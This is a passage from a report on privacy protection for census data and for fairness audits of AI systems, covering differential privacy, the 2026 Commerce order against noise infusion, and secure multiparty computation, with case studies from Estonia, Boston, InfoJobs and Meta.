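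Researchers can allow for the original noise because they know its distribution. The adjustment is much harder to allow for, since a change in one block depends on the counts in many others. The Bureau has published noisy counts from before the adjustment, but they are difficult to use. For the 2010 census, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) compares these counts, the adjusted figures and the results of swapping. The unadjusted counts were too noisy for direct use, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment removed enough noise to make TopDown about as accurate as swapping, although both could still produce fairly large errors in places with few residents.

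### What happened to the figures for small groups

Outside researchers began testing the system before the Bureau had settled on its budget. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) studied its effect on measures of health disparities, using a trial version of the 2010 figures with an epsilon of 4 for data on people. They calculated death rates by county and race twice, dividing the same deaths first by the published populations and then by the trial ones. The rates changed most for minority groups in small and rural counties. Even a modest error in such a small population can distort the rate. For example, 5 deaths among 100 people is a rate of 5%, but if the census shows only 80 people, the rate becomes 6.25%. Evaluators face the same problem when they divide an AI system's errors by a census count.

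Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) examined redistricting with a later trial version, which used an epsilon of 10.3 for people. They compared its populations for voting precincts with the published 2010 figures and simulated district maps from both. Racially or politically mixed precincts tended to lose people in the trial data, while more uniform ones tended to gain them. They also found that the noise hardly reduced anyone's ability to predict a voter's race from surname and address.

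Both studies measured accuracy against the published 2010 census figures, which swapping had already altered. Some of the differences they found could therefore come from errors in the 2010 figures.

The Bureau replied that these were trial versions. After the redistricting criticism, it raised epsilon for the data on people to 17.14 and tuned the system to meet an accuracy target. The target required that, in areas with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population be within 5 percentage points of its share in the census count at least 95% of the time. This is useful for drawing districts, but it doesn't cover the area's smaller groups, which are often the focus of an audit.

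Other evidence was more favourable to the system. In *Census TopDown* (2022), Duchin and colleagues used reconstructed data from Texas and found that states could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations. Courts and lawyers could still detect racially polarised voting, which they need to do to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022) proved that swapping causes larger expected errors in areas whose racial make-up differs more from that of the whole population. They then compared swapping with differential privacy by running a simulated linkage attack on demographic data protected by each method. Differential privacy represented minority groups about as accurately as swapping and protected them better. With swapping, members of minorities also faced more than their share of the privacy risk.

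*Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) adds that swapping and differential privacy can bias statistics in opposite directions, even when their errors are of similar size. A change in a small group's figures between 2010 and 2020 may therefore come partly from the change of method. Before 2020, many users treated the published figures as the truth because the Bureau kept the details of swapping secret. Differential privacy made the errors much more obvious, which probably explains some of the anger it caused.

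### The order against noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known as DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies." Both agencies must prefer coarsening, which includes rounding, combining groups and publishing ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would make a product much less accurate or usable. Each agency's director must review the relevant law with government lawyers before releasing a product.

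The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) interprets this definition to include record swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau therefore cannot return to record swapping, the method it used from 1990 to 2010.

The ban exempts data that the two agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and commissioned products that use no protected data. Existing publications can stay as they are. Outside researchers working with confidential census data may still use noise in their own reports, and so may Bureau employees in papers that carry a disclaimer. Employment products that use state unemployment insurance records can keep their noise until the Bureau renegotiates agreements that require it. Hart also reports that the Bureau may use "probabilistic rounding",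 which rounds up or down at random, except in products from the 2030 census.

The Department wants to put accuracy and public trust first. A spokesperson quoted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the figures, but did not respond to a request for examples. Officials also argue that users can see coarsening and suppression, and so can allow for them. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which takes no side, accepts part of this argument, since a coarsened figure is less detailed but still true, whereas noise changes the value.

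Critics reply that less detail can also make data less accurate for a given purpose. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the data users' association APDU, says modern methods often produce more accurate figures than rounding. It gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and may be too small for detailed tables. Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either far less useful or unsafe. Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

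The Department also issued the order without public consultation. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials defended it with anecdotes but no solid research. The same officials said that the Bureau's understanding of its confidentiality duty has not changed, and that it still may not publish tables from which someone could reconstruct and identify individual records. The Department is entitled to value accuracy more highly, but banning one family of methods doesn't necessarily make the data more accurate. If the risk of disclosure must stay as low as before, the Bureau will have to protect small groups by publishing less about them.

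### What has happened since

The first major product affected was the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households every year about subjects such as income, work and education. The survey had not adopted differential privacy, but it used other methods that the order bans. On 4 August the Bureau delayed the 2025 one-year figures indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in September asking for their release.

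The Bureau published them on 29 October, about six weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compares a sample of tables containing small counts with those from the previous four years and finds no conclusive evidence of missing data or systematic changes. This is reassuring, but the one-year figures cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for some simpler tables, and the risk of disclosure is greatest in smaller places.

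A better test will come with the five-year figures, which cover places of every size and normally appear in December. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a release in January 2027. These figures will combine four years of data protected under the old rules with one year under the new rules. Jarosz and colleagues expect the five-year figures for 2029 to be the first without any added noise. Until then, when a small group's population changes from one release to the next, an evaluator won't easily know how much of the change is real.

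The order has also disrupted plans for the 2030 census. *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, which the Census Bureau now marks as out of date, describes how staff compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding and swapping, against seven principles. They concluded that noise with a formal privacy guarantee was the best way to protect the total population of each block. In mid-2027, the Bureau plans to publish a demonstration product that uses methods that comply with the order, and to ask for comments.

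The last redistricting tables without added noise or swapping came from the 1980 census. Jarosz and colleagues note that these had less detail on race, no counts of voting-age people, and block figures for only some areas. The 2030 tables may have to omit some of the same detail. Leaked plans cite the order as a reason to drop the race question.

Accounts of the likely data losses differ. Hart, who attended a public session with Bureau leaders in August, reports their assurance that no products would disappear. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), drawing on notes from people at the same session, reports that the Bureau would withdraw entire datasets. The two accounts could be partly compatible if the Bureau kept every product but removed many of the tables inside it. At the session, one official acknowledged that small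 groups had historically been the hardest to protect and had suffered most from methods of protecting confidentiality.

### Group B under noise, rounding and suppression

The table compares the methods using the earlier example, in which an AI system makes errors on 32 of the 400 members of group B. It assumes that the group's size is public.

| Method | Published number of errors | What an evaluator can conclude about group B |
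|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, ε = 1 | Usually 29 to 35 | The error rate to within 0.75 points, 95% of the time |
| Laplace noise, ε = 0.1 | Usually 2 to 62 | The error rate to within 7.5 points, 95% of the time |
| Rounding to the nearest ten | 30 | The error rate is between 6.25% and 8.5% |
| A range | 0 to 49 | The error rate is between 0% and 12.25% |
| Combining it with group A | 532 among 10,400 people | Nothing about group B separately |
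| Suppressing counts below 10 | 32 | The error rate is exactly 8% |
| Suppressing counts below 50 | None | Nothing |

For this audit, rounding works well. Group A's error rate is 5%, and even the lowest rate for group B consistent with its rounded count shows that the system serves group B worse. But rounding fails for a group of 40 people with 4 errors, because the published count would be 0 and hide an error rate of 10%. Noise at an epsilon of 1 would at least give the evaluator a rough estimate.

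Noise can also be more accurate than rounding on average. Across all possible final digits, rounding to the nearest ten produces a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.9, compared with 1.4 for noise at an epsilon of 1. An agency could lower epsilon to about 0.5 before the noise became as inaccurate as the rounding. However, rounding never changes a count by more than 5, whereas noise at an epsilon of 1 does so in about 0.7% of releases.

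The order's distinction has little to do with accuracy, as probabilistic rounding shows. To round 32 to a multiple of ten without bias, an agency would publish 30 with a probability of 80% and 40 with a probability of 20%. The standard deviation of the error is 4, nearly three times that of the noise at an epsilon of 1. Yet this rounding does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite epsilon. If the count were exactly 30, the agency would always publish 30, so a published 40 would prove that the system had made more than 30 errors.

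If the agency used suppression and withheld only group B's count, anyone could recover it by subtracting group A's errors from the total, so the agency would have to withhold one of those figures too. Quinterno warns that gaps can spread through many tables in this way. Suppressing only counts below ten also would not have protected the colleague who joined group B in April, because the agency would have published both counts, 31 and 32, exactly.

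Statistical agencies elsewhere still use random changes. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has applied them to census counts since its 2006 census, and Britain's Office for National Statistics used a related technique, the cell key method, along with swapping for the 2021 census of England and Wales. Each person's record has a permanent random number, and software combines the numbers of everyone in a table cell to determine a small change to that cell's count. A user who requests the same cell repeatedly gets the same answer, so averaging doesn't remove the noise. When the colleague joins group B, however, her number changes the combination, so the difference between the March and April counts no longer reliably shows whether the system made an error about her.

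## Secure multiparty computation and its use in official statistics

Noise and rounding protect only what an organisation publishes after it has matched the group labels with the system's errors. With secure multiparty computation (MPC), the operator and the label holder can count group B's 32 errors without anyone seeing the matched records. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which several parties with private inputs x₁, …, xₙ jointly calculate y = f(x₁, …, xₙ) and no party learns anything about another's input beyond what y implies.

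### How secret sharing works

Many MPC systems use additive secret sharing. For example, suppose a group label is 1 for a member of group B and 0 for anyone else, and all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. To split a label of 1, the label holder picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, then calculates the second number, 65, which brings the total to 1 because 37 + 65 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. The label holder sends 37 to one server and 65 to another run by a different organisation.

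The server with 37 learns nothing about the label from that number, because 37 would have been just as likely if the label had been 0. The other server would then have received 64 instead of 65. The same reasoning applies to the server with 65.

The servers can nevertheless add up labels they cannot read. Suppose three people have labels of 1, 0 and 1.

| | Label | Share on server 1 | Share on server 2 |
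|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Ben | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Carla | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 2 | 28 | 75 |

Each server adds up its own column and reveals only the total. The two totals, 28 and 75, add up to 103, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 101. Two of the three people therefore belong to group B, but neither server can determine which two. The modulus must be larger than any count the servers might compute. With a modulus of 101, a count of 400 would come out as 97, so real systems use far larger numbers.

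### Why an audit needs multiplication

Separate totals for labels and errors are not enough to find group B's error rate. An audit has to multiply each person's label by that person's error. The product is 1 only if the person belongs to group B and the system made an error about them. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, write the average outcome of a group in this form:

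average = Σ yᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ,

where yᵢ is person i's outcome and gᵢ is 1 if the person belongs to the group. If y records errors, this is 32/400 for group B.

Multiplication is harder than addition because it requires multiplying numbers held by different servers. Suppose the system made an error about Ana, recorded as a 1 that the operator has split into 50 and 52. If each server multiplied its own two shares, the results would be 37 × 50 = 32 and 65 × 52 = 47 (modulo 101), which add up to 79 instead of 1. The full product, (37 + 65) × (50 + 52), also includes 37 × 52 and 65 × 50. Each of these needs a number from both servers, but if the servers exchanged their shares, they could work out Ana's label.

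The standard solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. Let u be 20, v be 7 and w be their product, 140, or 39 modulo 101. The servers hold shares of all three but know none of them. They jointly reveal the label minus u, which is 82, and the error minus v, which is 95. These differences disclose nothing, because u and v are random. The product the servers need is then

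w + 82v + 95u + 82 × 95 = 39 + 69 + 82 + 13 = 203,

which leaves a remainder of 1. Each server can calculate its share of this sum without further help. The servers repeat the process for all 10,400 people, add up the products and reveal only the total, 32.

Every multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages. Ten thousand multiplications are manageable, especially in one batch. Sorting records or matching them between two databases takes many more, which is usually why MPC is slow.

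### What the participants must trust

MPC is secure only if enough of the servers do not collude. If the two servers in the example compared their columns, they could read every label. Some protocols require most of the servers to be honest, while others protect the data as long as a single server is honest but usually need more computation and communication.

The servers must also follow the protocol, or the protocol must detect when they don't. Under passive security, a server may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives, but the protocol relies on it to calculate correctly. A dishonest server could add 10 to its share of the total and turn 32 errors into 42 without anyone noticing. Active security adds checks that detect such changes.

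Neither kind of security ensures that the inputs are true. If the operator leaves out 20 of group B's errors, the servers will calculate an error rate of 3%, and the system will appear to serve group B better than group A. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the operator has a reason to make its system look good. A protocol can reject an impossible value, such as an error recorded as 7, but it cannot detect a false value that is plausible.

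Other technologies also protect data during a calculation, but they require trust in different people.

| Method | Who or what can read individual records | What could expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party | Its staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever has the decryption key | The key holder obtaining the encrypted records |
| Secure hardware | A sealed area inside a processor | A flaw in the chip or a dishonest manufacturer |
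| MPC with secret sharing | Nobody, once the data holders have split the records | Collusion between servers |

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the key holder then decrypts the result. Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, decrypts the data but keeps them out of reach of the computer's owner. In the DUO audit, Statistics Netherlands acted as a trusted third party. This was simpler than any of the other methods, and it worked because the law already allowed the agency to hold the records.

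### Linking tax and education records in Estonia

Estonian universities suspected that computing students were dropping out because employers hired them too early. Of the students who enrolled between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012. As in an AI audit, the data needed to test this explanation were split between organizations. The Ministry of Education and Research held the study records, and the Tax and Customs Board held the income records, which it could not release individually because of tax secrecy.

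*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians linked the two databases in 2015. The ministry and the tax board each split their records into three shares before sending them anywhere. Cybernetica, which built the software, ran one server, and the state information system authority and the finance ministry's IT centre ran the other two. The software offered only passive security, so the three organisations signed a contract promising not to collude.

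The study covered 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records. Preparing them for analysis took about 385 hours, or 16 days. A laboratory test on a larger artificial dataset had taken 60 hours, but its servers were on a local network, while the real ones communicated over the internet. The organisations also had to restart the servers about 25 times, and each restart took up to a working day.

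Mistakes were slow to correct. The software treated a missing source of income as an unknown total, so most students appeared to have no income. Correcting this took six days of computing, and then another eight because an analyst had used the old version of the script. Someone also assigned the wrong codes to students who had quit or graduated. The resulting graphs looked plausible, and by the time anyone noticed the error, it was too late to redo them all. An analyst who could see the records would probably have caught these mistakes much sooner.

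The study found that only about 20% of computing students graduated in the period it covered, and that women were more likely to graduate than men. Bachelor's students in computing did not work more than other students, although master's students did. This gives little support to the universities' theory, at least for bachelor's degrees.

The statisticians also ran the study in the conventional way, leaving out students who shared their characteristics with fewer than two others. They lost between 10% and 30% of the sample, depending on the demographic group, and their estimates of how many students worked were off by 4% to 13%. MPC avoided this loss, which is an advantage when studying small groups. However, to save effort, the ministry sent the students' identity numbers directly to the tax board instead of using MPC for this step, so the board learned who had been a student.

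### Measuring pay gaps in Boston and Massachusetts

Boston began planning a study of pay gaps by gender and race in 2013. Employers supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared their payroll data. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisations the city approached to hold the data also feared lawsuits. Researchers at Boston University proposed MPC instead, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city and local employers, has used it since 2016.

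Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the calculation. Each employer adds a huge random number to its total pay for each group, sends the disguised total to the university and sends the random number to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers and gives the university only their sum. The university can subtract this from the sum of the disguised totals to get the combined pay for each group.

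The method needs only addition, because each employer already knows both the pay and the group of every employee. An operator could audit its AI system just as easily if it had the group labels, and it wouldn't need another organisation's data. Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that the university and the council could in theory collude to uncover an employer's figures. The arrangement relies on their reputations and legal liability to prevent this.

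Employers enter their figures in a spreadsheet through a web browser, usually during a two-week window, and can correct mistakes until it closes. The researchers have to program every question beforehand. If a result is surprising, they cannot look more closely at the data until the next round.

The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11% of employees in the metropolitan area. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned. The gap had shrunk from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents, partly because men's pay had fallen, a drop the data could not explain. The gap between white employees and employees of colour had grown from 27 cents to 31. Because employers volunteer, some of these changes could reflect which employers took part.

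Massachusetts has published a statewide report every year since 2025, using software from the same university. The *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2026) covers about 760,000 private-sector employees and 71,000 state and local government employees. It combines MPC with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 1.1875 for the private sector and 1.9 for government. Each published private-sector count has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the count in the data, and each government count has a 95% chance of being within 13. A difference of 45 hardly matters for the state's white or female workforce, but it would hide all 32 of group B's errors.

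The input privacy is weaker than the technology suggests, because the researchers could read each employer's figures before the encrypted calculation began. Employers with at least 100 staff must send the state a copy of their federal workforce report, usually as a PDF. The researchers extracted the figures with text-recognition software on computers that had never been connected to the internet, and corrected some by hand. They estimate that the remaining extraction errors affect at most 15,823 private-sector employees, so misread forms may distort some counts more than the noise does. The private-sector forms also contain no pay data, so the report shows which jobs people hold but not whether employers pay them equally.

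### Pilots in national and international agencies

US federal agencies have tested MPC mainly in demonstrations. In one, researchers linked two Department of Education databases to reproduce published averages of student aid. According to *A Federal Government Privacy-Preserving Technology Demonstration*, by Georgetown's Massive Data Institute, one analyst without much programming experience ran 123 experiments in 4.8 hours of computing time, and the results were accurate. The calculation was practical, but cooperation was probably easier because both databases belonged to the same department.

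A later project had more trouble getting data than calculating with them. America's DataHub Consortium's *Secure Multiparty Computation* lists a $1,350,447 award for a case study from September 2025 to August 2026 to help plan a National Secure Data Service. The contractor's account, Stealth Software Technologies' *Secure Multiparty Computation*, says the team used only synthetic data, which imitate real records without describing real people. Even so, permission to use one bank's synthetic dataset was still unresolved after about three months, and lawyers advised that agreements designed for the new technology could not be ready within 10 or 11 months.

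The software could match records only if the identifying details were identical. Allowing for typing errors would have required orders of magnitude more computing. An AI audit could have the same problem when it links an operator's users to a label holder's records. If members of group B more often have names with several spellings, the audit will fail to match more of them, and the unmatched people may have different error rates from the rest.

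Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran the JOCONDE project (April 2024 to March 2026) to design a shared service for statistical offices and their partners, so that they would not need to build a new system for every study. *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) describes how participants would sign an exact specification of each calculation before it starts. The servers would run MPC inside secure hardware, so an attacker would have to defeat both protections. A participant could also run one of the servers and stop the calculation at any time. Cybernetica, which carried out the work, reports that the project delivered a full specification and a small prototype, and left the production system to future projects.

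The United Nations' PET Lab, which tests privacy-enhancing technologies for official statistics, began a pilot with several national offices in 2022. *National Statistics, Education and Transport*, a collection of examples on the British government's website, describes the pilot as combining MPC, differential privacy and secure hardware. The pilot initially used public trade data from the UN's Comtrade portal, so it put no confidential records at risk. OpenMined, a non-profit that co-founded the lab, now describes a cross-border pilot of federated learning, in which each office analyses its own data and shares only the results.

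### Existing labels and exact results

These projects all used existing data. The Estonian ministry knew each student's gender, Boston's employers had their employees' race and gender on file, and Massachusetts reuses reports that the federal government has required since 1966. MPC allowed the organisations to combine such records, but it could not have supplied race or gender where the records lacked it.

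People can also provide secret shares of their own data, as Kilbertus and colleagues proposed for group labels. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning on Web Browsing for Public Opinion* uses secret-shared browsing data from nearly 8,000 people to estimate support for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election.

MPC also provides no output privacy, so the differencing attack works as well on its results as on an ordinary table. If only two employers took part in a pay study, each could subtract its own total from the result and learn the other's. And if the Boston data included only one Black woman in an executive job, the average pay for that category would be her salary.

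Ricciato (2023), who works on JOCONDE at Eurostat, therefore combines two protections, secure computing while an office produces its statistics and disclosure control when it publishes them. The office can round the results, add noise or withhold figures for groups below a minimum size. The Estonian software supported differential privacy, but the team left it off to show how accurate the results could be. Stealth Software Technologies expects most statistical uses of MPC to need this kind of protection, since a company that refuses to share data without MPC is also unlikely to accept the release of unaltered results.

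The servers can add the noise before anyone sees the exact count, but no single server should choose it, because that server could then subtract it. Instead, each of two servers can add its own noise to its share of the total. At an epsilon of 1, the noise in the published count would have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.4. If one server subtracted its own noise, the other's would remain, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The Census Bureau could not use this method in its own statistics under the June 2026 order, but it could program the servers to round the count or withhold it if the group is too small.

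### How far each method has entered routine production

Differential privacy has had a much larger role in official statistics than MPC. It was introduced in a 2006 research paper and protected the 2020 US census, but the Commerce Department later ordered the Census Bureau to stop using it. MPC dates from the 1980s, but among these projects only the Boston and Massachusetts reports have become regular publications, and the Massachusetts researchers can read the forms before encrypting the figures. The Estonian study was a single project, and the federal and Eurostat systems are still demonstrations and prototypes. Siil (2025) writes in *Legal and Policy Considerations Arising from the Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* that adoption of privacy technologies in general has been "slower than expected by many."

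One reason is probably that an agency can add noise to data it already holds without asking anyone else, whereas MPC requires several organisations to agree on contracts, data formats and who runs the servers. Statistical agencies also often don't need MPC, because the law lets many of them collect the records they need and combine them in-house. An outside evaluator of an AI system rarely has such powers, so it has more to gain from MPC, provided the operator agrees to take part.

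## Encrypted audits of AI systems

Suppose the operator in the running example agrees to take part. It knows how its system treated each of the 10,400 users but has no group labels. To audit the system with MPC, the operator and a second organisation must match each user's outcome to that user's group label, count each group's errors under encryption, and reveal only the results.

### Matching people without exchanging lists

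Matching is easiest if the organisations plan for it before any user provides a label. The operator can assign each user a random identifier and pass it on when sending the user to the other organisation's form. That organisation stores the answer under the identifier, which only the operator can link to the user.

A label holder that collected its records earlier, for another purpose, has no such identifier. Both sides may have email addresses, but scrambling these with a public formula would not hide them, because anyone could scramble a list of likely addresses and compare the results. Instead, both sides usually encrypt every address, each with its own secret key, using a method that gives the same result whichever key is applied first.

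For example, suppose a public formula turns a woman's address into the number 5. Each side encrypts a number by raising it to the power of its own key and taking the remainder after dividing by 23. The operator's key is 3, so it calculates 5³, which leaves 10, and sends 10 to the label holder. The label holder's key is 7, so it calculates 10⁷, which leaves 14. The label holder has the same address in its own records, so it also calculates 5⁷, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to the operator. The operator calculates 17³, which also leaves 14. The two records match, although neither side has shown the other an address. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards from them. LinkedIn matches its members this way, and Osoba and colleagues report that it discards the doubly encrypted identifiers before the calculation starts.

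xD, a technology team at the US Census Bureau, has tried this kind of matching for audits, using an open-source protocol from Google. *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), by xD, describes a hypothetical case in which a government agency has built a model but only the Census Bureau has demographic data. The agency attaches an encrypted 1 to each person for whom the model was right and an encrypted 0 to everyone else. Both sides then learn how many people appear in both datasets, and the agency also learns the sum of those people's numbers. In the running example, a comparison with group B's list would return 400 people and 368 correct decisions, an error rate of 8%. A comparison with group A's list would return 10,000 people and 9,500 correct decisions, an error rate of 5%.

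The demonstration used public data. The team hoped that the Census Bureau would eventually offer "Demographic Disparities as a Service" to trusted partners, but in June 2026 the latest post on xD's news page was from February 2025. *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Walton and Lazovich, 2024) lists the method's disadvantages as the computation it requires and privacy attacks. In one simple attack, the agency submits a single person and compares her with group B's list, and the number of matches shows whether she belongs to the group.

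### Counting errors with split labels

In that arrangement, the Census Bureau would hold readable labels. If the labels instead exist only as secret shares, the operator holds one share of each and the third party holds the other. Encrypted multiplication then gives 500 errors among 10,000 people in group A and 32 among 400 in group B.

The operator and the third party can skip the encrypted multiplication if the operator tells the third party which identifiers belong to the 532 people the system got wrong. Each side then adds up its own shares for those people, and the two sums combine to give 32. The third party learns the outcomes for those 532 identifiers, but not which people they belong to.

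The two sides could also do the division under encryption and reveal only the error rates, 5% and 8%. This adds little privacy, since anyone who knows that group B has 400 members can calculate from the 8% rate that it had 32 errors.

### From a trusted third party to a hidden model

Early proposals did not use encryption. *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposed ways to reduce discrimination when the operator does not collect sensitive data. In one of them, according to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, a trusted third party stores the data needed to discover discrimination and helps build fairness into the model. Kilbertus and colleagues objected that people would have to disclose their attributes to the third party, which might be hacked, and that the operator would have to disclose its model.

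Their own design removes both requirements by having each user's browser split the label between the operator and a regulator. The operator enters its model into the encrypted calculation, so the regulator can check it against a fairness condition without seeing how it works. They tested this on five public datasets of 512 to 65,536 records each, including credit, police stop and criminal justice data. On a laptop, checking a model took less than a second and training a new one to meet the condition took 1 to 111 minutes, excluding some preparation that the two sides can do in advance. The models were simple logistic regressions, and the regulator could read everything about the users except their sensitive attributes.

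*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) hides the test data as well as the model. An investigator with a labelled test set splits it among several servers, and the company splits its model among the same servers. The servers run the model on the test data, calculate the results for each group and send them to the investigator. The table shows how long this took for a credit-scoring model tested on 200 people and an emotion-recognition model tested on 56 images.

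| | Three servers, passive security | Three servers, active security | Two servers, passive security | Two servers, active security |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 credit records | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 56 images | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |

The versions with three servers are faster because they assume that at most one server is dishonest.

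Running the image model under encryption took nearly all of the 11.9 hours, while calculating the error rates took less than four minutes. Pentyala and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of test cases and the size of the model. At that rate, 10,400 images would take about an hour and a half in the fastest configuration and three months in the slowest. Hiding a large language model would be impractical at these speeds, because such models have many billions of parameters and the image model had only 1.48 million. An operator who runs the model normally and enters only the outcomes avoids almost all of the encrypted computation, but the other side then has to trust those outcomes.

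### The InfoJobs protocol

He and colleagues chose the cheaper option in *Co-designing for Compliance*, the most detailed plan so far for auditing a commercial AI system with MPC. Computer scientists and lawyers wrote the paper with staff of InfoJobs, a job site based in Barcelona.

After someone applies for a job, the platform sends them, with a random identifier, to a page run by an independent third party such as a research centre or a non-profit. There they can choose to give their ethnicity, gender or other attributes. The third party splits the answer into two secret shares, gives one to the platform, keeps the other, and then deletes the original. If the applicant declines to answer, the third party splits a dummy value of −1 instead, so the platform receives a share for every applicant and cannot tell who answered.

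To calculate a group's results, the two sides test under encryption whether each hidden label equals the group's code, which gives a 1 or a 0. They then multiply and add as before, using outcomes such as whether a company hired the applicant. For a combined group such as older women, they multiply the results of two tests. Another test removes the dummy values.

The metrics cover several stages of hiring. Pool diversity is a group's share of the applicants, which for group B would be 3.8%. The protocol also compares groups' selection rates and their true positive rates, the second of which is called the equal opportunity comparison. Group exposure estimates the share of recruiters' attention each group gets, assuming recruiters look more often at the top of a ranked list. If the first three places have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, a woman ranked third behind two men makes up a third of the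 pool but gets 23% of the attention.

Measuring equal opportunity requires knowing who was qualified. A large platform cannot have people judge every applicant, so the InfoJobs team expects to rely on an algorithm's matching scores, which it acknowledges may be biased. Such bias could seriously distort the audit. In the running example, the system selects 60 of the 80 qualified people in group B, or 75%, compared with 90% in group A. If the matching scores also wrongly class the 20 rejected people as unqualified, the audit will show a selection rate of 60 out of 60 for group B, and a 15-point disadvantage will appear as a 10-point advantage.

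In one of two tests of the protocol, the researchers checked its arithmetic. They generated pools of 10 to 10,000 artificial applicants, with built-in penalties for women and older people, and calculated the metrics with and without encryption. The results differed by about one part in a billion. This shows that the software calculates correctly, but not that the metrics would reveal discrimination in real hiring data.

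InfoJobs then ran the system on 1,778,532 real applications that 687,638 candidates made between January and June 2024. This took about 46 minutes on a computing cluster, which is fast enough for daily monitoring. However, InfoJobs played both roles itself, without a third party, using ages and genders that candidates had already given the site. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the protocol would perform between separate organisations, and the Estonian study of students and taxes took far longer over the internet than in the laboratory.

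He and colleagues do not report whether the platform's AI ranking treated any group worse. Their one example from the dashboard shows only who applied for an advertised job. Women made up 39.39% of its applicants, compared with 35.09% for similar jobs and 43.30% across the platform. A data scientist spent about five months building the dashboard, mostly joining data sources and designing the display. The team found it harder to help staff and clients interpret the metrics than to calculate them, and could not decide how large a gap should trigger an alert.

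The third party also sees every label before splitting it. The paper states that neither party can access the raw data, but this is true only after the third party has deleted the labels. Applicants have to trust it to delete them, and a hacker with access to its server could read new labels as they arrived. Splitting the label in the applicant's browser, as Kilbertus and colleagues propose, would remove this risk with hardly any extra computation. Applicants would still have to trust whoever wrote the web page, since a dishonest page could copy the label before splitting it.

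### Meta's survey of Instagram users

Meta has used outside partners. Austin (2021) announced in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* that the company would estimate users' race from surnames and postcodes and supplement the estimates with an encrypted survey. In July 2022, Instagram began inviting a random selection of its US users to state their race or ethnicity (Instagram, 2022).

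According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022), Meta gives each respondent a random identifier and sends them to a survey hosted by the polling company YouGov. YouGov sees the answers but not the respondents' accounts, and Meta can match identifiers to accounts but can't see the answers. YouGov splits the answers among outside institutions, including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida, and deletes the originals within 30 days.

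To measure a disparity, Meta encrypts a figure for each respondent, such as a model's output, and sends the encrypted figures to the institutions. The institutions sum the figures for the group Meta has chosen, add noise for differential privacy, and return an encrypted total that Meta can decrypt. Meta learns a single number from each request.

YouGov therefore holds readable answers, without names, for up to a month. During that time, YouGov and Meta could identify every respondent by combining their records. After YouGov deletes the answers, identifying respondents would require the institutions to pool their shares and Meta to supply the list of accounts, which is considerably less likely.

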